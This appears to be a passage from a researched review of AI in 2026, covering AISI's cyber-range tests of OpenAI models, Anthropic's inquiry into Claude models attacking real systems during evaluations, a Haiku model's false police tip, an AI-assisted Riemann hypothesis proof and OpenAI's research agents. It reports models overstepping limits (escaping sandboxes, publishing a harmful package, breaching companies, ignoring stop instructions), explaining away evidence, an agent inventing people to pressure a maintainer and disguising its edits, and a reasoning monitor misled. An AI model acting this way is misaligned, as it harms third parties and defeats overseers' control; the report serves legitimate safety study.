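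OpenAI explains that under its safety rules, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI thought its results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached that level, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

### Conditions that made Zero Energy easier

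AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. No security team was watching the network, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. The lack of defenders is probably the biggest difference from a well-defended company, where staff would have many chances to notice something wrong during 15 hours of experiments.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. Because the models started partly inside the network, the results don't show whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

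Other differences are harder to weigh. Zero Energy had no cloud services or real users, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and its software lacked the latest updates. It also had none of the forgotten old systems that make many real networks easier to attack. AISI thought larger budgets, better scaffolds or human guidance could improve the models' results.

In a second set of tests, the security company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones, but on none in the top category, "Elite".

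### Claude on real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the first three cases. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in records that its first search had missed, and it disclosed the case on 9 September.

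Irregular had built all four tests. In each, Claude had to retrieve a secret from a fictional organisation's machine and was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because Irregular and Anthropic had misunderstood each other about the setup. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude could attack. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it did on real systems | How it treated signs that they were real |
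|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to end its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, then entered a security company's database | Explained them away |
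| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its own target shut down | Decided that the internet was a replica, but stopped after recognising a real company |

Mythos 5 put its package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware.

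### The evidence the models discounted

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if this was the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the websites' identity, and it took the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as proof that somebody had staged the scene. When it ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it again concluded that the internet was simulated. It even looked for money to pay for a phone number, which an exercise of this kind would be unlikely to require. When security companies installed the package, it took them for scripted characters.

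Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have read these signs correctly by showing separate copies of the model the same results one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said this of only about 1 per cent of them, so it could recognise the evidence but hardly ever did so while pursuing the task.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Anthropic replayed the run, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 had decided to publish the package, it said they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By action 250 of 1,881, the figure had fallen to about 15 per cent, although the evidence that the internet was real had been growing.

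In another experiment, Anthropic added stronger signs that the target was real just before that decision. Mythos 5 then mentioned that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent, the same as before. Only a plain statement that the site was on the public internet stopped it from publishing there. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22 per cent of replays.

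The internal research model was more careful and ran tests to find out whether it was connected to the real internet, but it interpreted the results in favour of continuing. It counted 31 per cent of them as signs of a real system, while separate copies of the model counted 66 per cent. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, but made the mistake of hardly questioning whether it had permission to attack it.

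### How Anthropic judged the behaviour

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. In September it changed its view, saying it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

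The September analysis also weakened a reassuring result from July, when Anthropic noted that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If that chance stayed the same for each further ten actions, the model would have about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100. But if its earlier decisions made it more likely to carry on, it might never have stopped.

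Anthropic did not find that the models had pursued their own goals, worked with other agents, hidden what they did or tried to evade oversight. It also did not find a single cause in their training. A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

These findings apply only to Anthropic's four incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate incident in July, when AISI tested seven models that it had deliberately given internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left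 messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The lack of concealment and cooperation in Anthropic's four incidents is therefore weak evidence of how these models behave in general.

### The false police tip and other real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported milder problems on real websites, including sites run by US federal, state and local agencies. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that the problems had "minimal real-world impact" and called most of them "persistence". Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, explains that this means Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

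In one case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after a practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* also describes how Mythos 5 obtained public data that a state agency charged for.

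The best-known case happened on 18 July, when Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the police tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page described no suspect. Anthropic interpreted the record as showing that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The tip went to spam and never reached detectives.

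Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms in general. Nobody can write a complete list of what an agent must not do on a random page, so the agent has to recognise for itself that it should not send an invented example to a police tip line. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

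### Finding a way through and knowing when to stop

An agent can be skilled at moving through a system without knowing what the system is or whether it should act in it. Mythos 5 worked around obstacles for hours while misjudging what system it was in. Opus 4.7 knew what system it was in but not whether it was allowed to be there. In Zero Energy, AISI had settled in advance what the system was and whether the model should act in it, so GPT-6 Astra's success there is evidence only of its skill at moving through a system. AISI had found in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than OpenAI's earlier models to make unauthorised attacks on software that others rely on.

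Agents can sometimes learn a lot about their surroundings. In April, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment and tried to hide who was running it, but the agent still worked out AISI's name and identified a staff member. Mythos 5's difficulty was more in how it used the clues it had than in a lack of them.

Human error explains much of the four Anthropic incidents. The models would not have reached real companies if the tests had been properly sealed. Anthropic had also told them something false about the internet. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not in itself a warning. Clearer instructions might also have helped. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays, but the figure fell to 40 per cent if it took three more turns after the reminder.

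Models behaved very differently under the same conditions, which the setup cannot explain. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the reconstruction, so their 30 per cent rate may overstate the danger. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44.

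The agents' misbehavior in AISI's case also did not depend on being falsely told that the internet was unavailable. A faulty prompt led some agents to believe the task had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly. OpenAI's models had to break out of their test environment before they could reach Hugging Face. Human error gave Claude the opportunity to attack real companies, but the models' judgment was also at fault, most clearly in Mythos 5.

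### Who set the tasks and who was watching

People set the security exercises, and the agents broke them into smaller problems. This led Mythos 5 to look for a phone number, which nobody had asked it to do. Haiku had a larger role in defining the problem in the case of the police tip, because Anthropic had asked it to invent the tasks as well as perform them.

The testers defined success as retrieving a particular secret. That is easy to check, but it leaves out any harm done along the way.

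AISI monitored the Zero Energy runs separately to keep the models within the test's limits. During its July incident, AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised actions began, and stopped every run within about an hour. Nobody stepped in during Anthropic's four incidents, and unlike a robotaxi, which can ask remote staff for advice, the agents had nobody to ask. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with an added command that let it end a broken task without penalty, the model always used the command within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

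Anthropic checked the records long after the event and did not find the January incident until August. The two affected organisations that it could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later tested automatic monitors on the records of three incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the internet was simulated.

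## The Riemann hypothesis: a problem set in 1859 and solved with AI in 2026

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. Mathematics allows a much stricter check, because a computer can test every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, and it became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

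### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25 per cent of the first 100 whole numbers but only about 7.8 per cent of the first million. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who taught Riemann, found that near a large number n, about one number in every ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to any number. For the first million numbers, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498 (Datta, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, 2026). For the first trillion, the estimate is wrong by 38,262 (Freedom Bunker, *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?*, 2026).

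The Riemann hypothesis limits this error to roughly the square root of x. In 1976 the mathematician Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the error is less than √x × ln x ÷ (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards.

| Primes up to | Actual error | Limit if the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 129 | about 550 |
| 1 trillion | 38,262 | about 1.1 million |

Riemann himself stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which links a sum over all whole numbers to a product over the primes:

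1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …

He extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, all the other points have a real part of exactly 1/2. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count. The wave grows like x raised to the power of the zero's real part, so a real part of 1/2 gives √x. If a single zero had a real part of 0.8, its wave would grow like x^0.8 and the error would eventually exceed the limit in the table.

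Computers had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros before 2026. That could never settle the question, since infinitely many remained.

### Why it mattered, and why it is well defined

Riemann wanted a proof but gave up after a few quick attempts, because he did not need one for the paper he was writing. *proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a web page that collects failed attempts by others, quotes his explanation. David Hilbert later put the hypothesis on his list of problems for the twentieth century, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution.

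By then many mathematicians had proved theorems that assumed the hypothesis or a broader version of it. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the broader version also covers primes sorted by remainder. For example, every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and the generalised hypothesis limits how far the count in each group can differ from its estimate. Alpöge's proof also covers this version, so the theorems that assumed it no longer depend on an unproved statement. The proof has no immediate practical applications, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

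The problem was extremely difficult but well defined. A proof had to start from the axioms of mathematics and follow the rules of logic, and every step could be checked. A computer could even do the checking, because Loeffler and Stoll had written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, a shared library of computer-checked mathematics, as they described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

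Nobody could list in advance the ideas a proof might need. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao of UCLA said that people prized the problem partly because a solution would probably require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Simon had made a similar point about proofs that depend on an analogy with another proof, and Alpöge and Claude's proof began with such an analogy.

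### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

After graduating from Harvard in 2014, Alpöge told a television interviewer that he dreamed of solving the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that in July 2026 he and Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture.

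The work on the hypothesis took about six weeks. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz traces Alpöge's timeline from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, when the proof of the generalised hypothesis was complete.

The analogy was with a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. He proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the task is to show that a curve has no more than a certain number of points. He built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each point, just as (x − 2)³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has 50 at every point, there can be at most 20 points. Stepanov could use derivatives to check for repeats, because the derivative of a polynomial is also zero wherever the polynomial has a repeated zero. Whole numbers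 have no derivatives, so nobody could copy the method directly.

Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guided the work to the corresponding case for whole numbers. There he found a possible substitute for the repeated zeros, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, in which each link replaces one repeat. Claude proposed the length of the chain, about √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, or 1,000 links when X is a million. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* divides the credit the same way.

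The chains supply the hardest part of the argument, which *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides into three steps:

1. The chains limit how far certain weighted counts of primes can rise above their expected values. The limit holds throughout some very long stretches of numbers, and there are such stretches as far out as anyone cares to look. One that started at 10,000 would run to a million.
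2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would push a count over the limit somewhere in those stretches, so no such zero exists.
3. Zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of 1/2. A zero at 0.4 would need a partner at 0.6, which the second step has ruled out, so every zero must lie exactly on the line.

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He has little experience with the advanced theory behind the theta lifts. He based his description of those parts on a summary Claude wrote, and warned that it "might make zero sense".

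The only source for this division of the work is Alpöge himself. The code records each step but not who thought of it, and his employer, which sells Claude, had listed its shares on the stock market the day before. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, but he was presumably relying on Alpöge's account. That account is at least plausible, since Alpöge claims the part that matches his training and credits Claude with the part he admits he can't fully explain.

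### How mathematicians checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs, instead of a readable paper. An ordinary proof leaves out steps that readers can fill in. To show that two even numbers have an even sum, a mathematician might write only 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean also requires a proof of the rule for taking out the common factor, which can be an existing one. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

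The kernel does not check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Code can pass even if it proves a slightly different statement or assumes something it should have proved. CzechCrunch reports that people had recently found such problems in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs.

The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib therefore checked four things, described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. On 21 November, a day after the release, the communities certified the result as correct.

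Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, checked the proof with two programs, one of which took just over 3 minutes and the other about 28, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Few problems have a wider gap between how hard it is to find an answer and how hard it is to check it.

The communities' certificate covered only the original hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, also checked the generalised version. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems depend on and found no errors. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's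 programming agent, but the results came from the checking programs. He published his scripts so that others could repeat the work.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six kernels accepted it in Rubinstein's checks the next day.

The hypothesis is therefore proved, but people are still working out how the proof works. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and said that nobody yet fully understood it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about why something is true and that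 this proof does not explain why. Brian Conrad of Stanford University thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

Rubinstein has started a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft runs to 265 pages, and the main inequality still depends on thirteen statements that the draft does not prove outright. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on a different approach for almost 12 years without AI. He released his 940-page draft on the same day as Alpöge's proof, and it still has gaps.

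### One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

AI settled another long-standing question that autumn. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems where a number can sometimes be factored in more than one way. Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way, so 6 is 2 × 3. If √−5 is also allowed, 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians use an object called the class group to measure how far a system is from having unique factorisation.

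In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often various kinds of class group occur. One prediction concerns the elements that return to the start when combined with themselves five times. Each class group has 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5 such elements, and the average across a large family of class groups should be exactly 2. Mathematicians proved the matching result for 3 in 1971, but nobody proved the case of 5 for the next 55 years, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). DeepMind's team of agents, Cogentic, found the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and DeepMind checked the main theorems in Lean, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

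### Tao's worry about easy answers

*Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) reports that Tao has warned of a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. When researchers can hand any question to an AI, they lose their feel for which questions are hard and which would be fruitful. This makes it harder to find the few far-reaching questions, a task that still falls to people.

Recent forecasts give this some support. About five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, Tao suggested that the Riemann hypothesis might be solved in "maybe 2050", and forecasters on the website Metaculus expected 2035. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day period at 0.05 per cent. After the announcement, according to Mowshowitz, the betting odds of P versus NP, another famous problem, being settled before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to over 50 per cent in about a week. If a single proof can change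 expectations that much, people have a poor idea of what is hard for AI. P versus NP is still unsolved, however, so the difficulty has not disappeared.

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* goes further, arguing that quick solutions could use up the supply of good conjectures, which are scarce and which mathematicians find while struggling with old ones. Failed attempts do produce useful mathematics. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey from February, describes a method that approximates the first 50 zeros using only the five primes below 13, with the best approximation accurate to more than 50 decimal places. The method did not prove the hypothesis, but it revealed a connection with information theory.

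The supply of good questions would be safer if AI could propose them as well as answer them. Programs have proposed conjectures for decades. The program AM only rediscovered known ones, but in the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti, which proposed new ones about networks of points and lines. One was that the average distance between two points is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no direct link between any two of them. In a row of five points, each linked to the next, the average distance is 2 and the largest such set has 3 points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988, in *The Average Distance and the Independence Number*.

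AI systems now propose new concepts too. In 1957 Hugo Hadwiger conjectured that eight smaller copies of any solid without dents or holes are enough to cover it. This is equivalent to saying that eight distant lamps can light its whole surface. Two lamps on opposite sides leave a thin, irregular band in the dark. Google's system, based on Gemini 4 Carbon, identified this "shadow boundary" and found a way to divide it into six pieces, each lit by one lamp, for a total of eight lamps. Infobae's *Gemini 4 Carbon de Google resolvió un problema matemático de 70 años* (2026) reports that Dror Eger, Sariel Har-Peled and Goran Žužić used the concept in their paper on the proof.

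So mathematicians have taken up both conjectures and concepts that came from machines, but these examples are modest. Chung's theorem answered a neat question about networks, and the shadow boundary was a tool for solving a problem Hadwiger had set. Neither has guided research across a whole field as the Riemann hypothesis did. It may also be too early to judge the proposals of 2026, since Riemann's own remark took decades to become a central problem. For now, the main results of the autumn fit Tao's claim that people have to identify the far-reaching questions, because they all answered questions people had already asked.

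### Who set the problem and who checked the proof

Riemann posed the problem. Alpöge chose to work on it and picked the approach. Claude dealt with smaller problems that came up during the work, such as the length of the chain.

A proof succeeded if it followed the rules of logic and proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. To award its prize, the Clay Institute also requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the money.

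Alpöge could redirect Claude throughout, although towards the end he was less able to judge what it was doing. In November, Google's system Cogentic worked more independently on a result that improved a 1992 guarantee on how long it takes to factorise whole numbers. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Google's researchers gave Cogentic an initial instruction, and the system produced the proof and the Lean version without any more human input. Leaving an agent to work on a proof alone carries as little risk as AlphaZero's training games did.

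Programs checked every step of Alpöge's proof. People checked that it proved the right theorem, which required examining only Mathlib's few-line statement and the definitions behind it.

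## AI agents in the daily work of OpenAI's researchers

A computer could check every step of Alpöge and Claude's proof, but most of AI researchers' daily work can't be checked this way. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published two reports on how its researchers use coding agents, including its agent Codex. The requests in these reports are closer to ordinary work than METR's time-horizon tasks, because people made them to get something done and nobody chose them for being easy to score.

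In the first report, on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second report, on 18 November, covered a longer period and used an updated method.

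### What the agents spent their time on

OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one agent workday. By October its researchers averaged 5.7 agent workdays each per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10 per cent ran at least 16. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day.

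An agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful, so OpenAI also looked at what the agents were doing. For the September report, it used a list from the research group Epoch AI to sort their output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote code for experiments and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Several teams had held office hours for colleagues whose experiments were failing. Attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding them.

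High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. This measure understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for a project may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so the counting method probably doesn't fully explain the low figure.

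### What counts as finishing alone

OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It calculated September's success rates only from tasks whose outcomes it could determine, which probably favours well-defined work. If a researcher asks an agent to repair a crashed training run, success is clear from whether the run restarts, but a request for ideas about what to try next may never have a clear outcome.

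A success in the September report could include human help. Over six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The main figures in November were for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were finishing the longer tasks more often than they had finished the shorter ones in March. But they worked on their own only after a researcher had chosen and described the task, and a researcher still had to decide whether to use the result. Work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

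Success also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI and iXBT give these rates:

| Task | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to notice when something goes wrong. Building a training environment requires more judgment, because it involves inventing tasks for a model and deciding how to score them. METR's agents had also struggled to design evaluations, which is similar work. But the need for judgment does not explain every result in the table, since agents did worst at writing the code that runs finished models, which has a fairly clear purpose.

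Researchers valued the agents despite these rates. OpenAI asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. The question was hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of what the agents are worth. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

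### Who had the ideas behind two models

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models had come from. It had released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on the day of the second report. Infobae gives the answers by team. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is the later work on its behaviour and skills.

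| Team | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All the main ideas came from people | Researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex |
| Post-training | All from people | All from people |
| Safety monitoring | All from people | All from people |

The models helped carry out the ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one pretraining researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

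This is a real but small change over about two months. It affected one team, and in both cases Codex contributed during a conversation with a researcher who was already working on the problem. The evidence also relies on people's memory of who thought of what. Researchers may take too much credit for ideas that grew out of a long exchange, or give Codex too much because its contribution surprised them.

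The researchers still thought they were better than agents at judging which ideas were worth testing. Some complained of "AI slop", plausible but poor work that needed close review before anyone used it on a larger scale. One pretraining researcher agreed that people were better at judging ideas but had "no confidence" that the advantage would last, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

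### Naam's case that reliable work lasts minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam used the company data to criticise forecasts based on METR's chart. He calculated the length of task that agents finish 80 per cent of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he allowed for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google, which published similar data for a single period with its model Gemini 4 Argon.

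Naam compared these figures with the time horizons that METR's tasks would predict. A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gives a rough estimate of its time horizon, and every five points doubles the 80% horizon. The predictions were about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which were 33 and 41 times too long.

He also argued that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This matters more than the size of the gap. At the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated in January, agents would close a 33-fold gap in less than two years, but they may take far longer if they improve more slowly at real work than at METR's tasks.

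OpenAI's two rates for each month allow a rough check of both claims. Fitting METR's curve to them, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives these lengths:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished half the time | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task finished 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The lower row supports Naam, but it is less certain than the upper row because all of OpenAI's rates in the calculation are well below 80 per cent. In the upper row, however, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than in METR's January estimate. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a vague request.

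The lower row matters less when mistakes are easy to spot. A researcher who can quickly see that a chart is wrong loses little by asking an agent to make it, even if the agent fails half the time.

Much of the gap could come from whose working time is measured, since people new to METR's software took 5 to 18 times as long to repair it as METR's own staff did. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If that means a researcher who already knows the code, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might count as two or three hours on METR's scale. Naam accepts that this difference could be as much as tenfold, which would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

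Unclear requests also lower the companies' success rates. Naam adjusts for them, which makes the comparison with METR's tasks fairer because METR gives every agent full instructions. But working out what a colleague wants is part of most jobs, so the adjustment removes some of the open-ended work that the company data could have captured.

The hardest problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent on routine repairs and from 10 to 30 per cent on new experiments. If researchers used to delegate only repairs and now delegate equal numbers of both, the overall rate falls from 60 to 55 per cent, even though the agent has improved at both. The overall rate can also rise without the agent improving, if researchers learn which requests usually work and stop making the others. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what people delegate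 may explain part of the rise since March.

Naam is therefore right that agents cannot yet reliably do hours of real research unsupervised. His claim that they are improving slowly is less well supported, because it depends on the 80 per cent standard and on requests that changed from month to month.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Finishing more tasks does not necessarily speed up a company's research, because the work may then have to wait for computing power or someone's decision. METR studied the overall pace of research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use and holding about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

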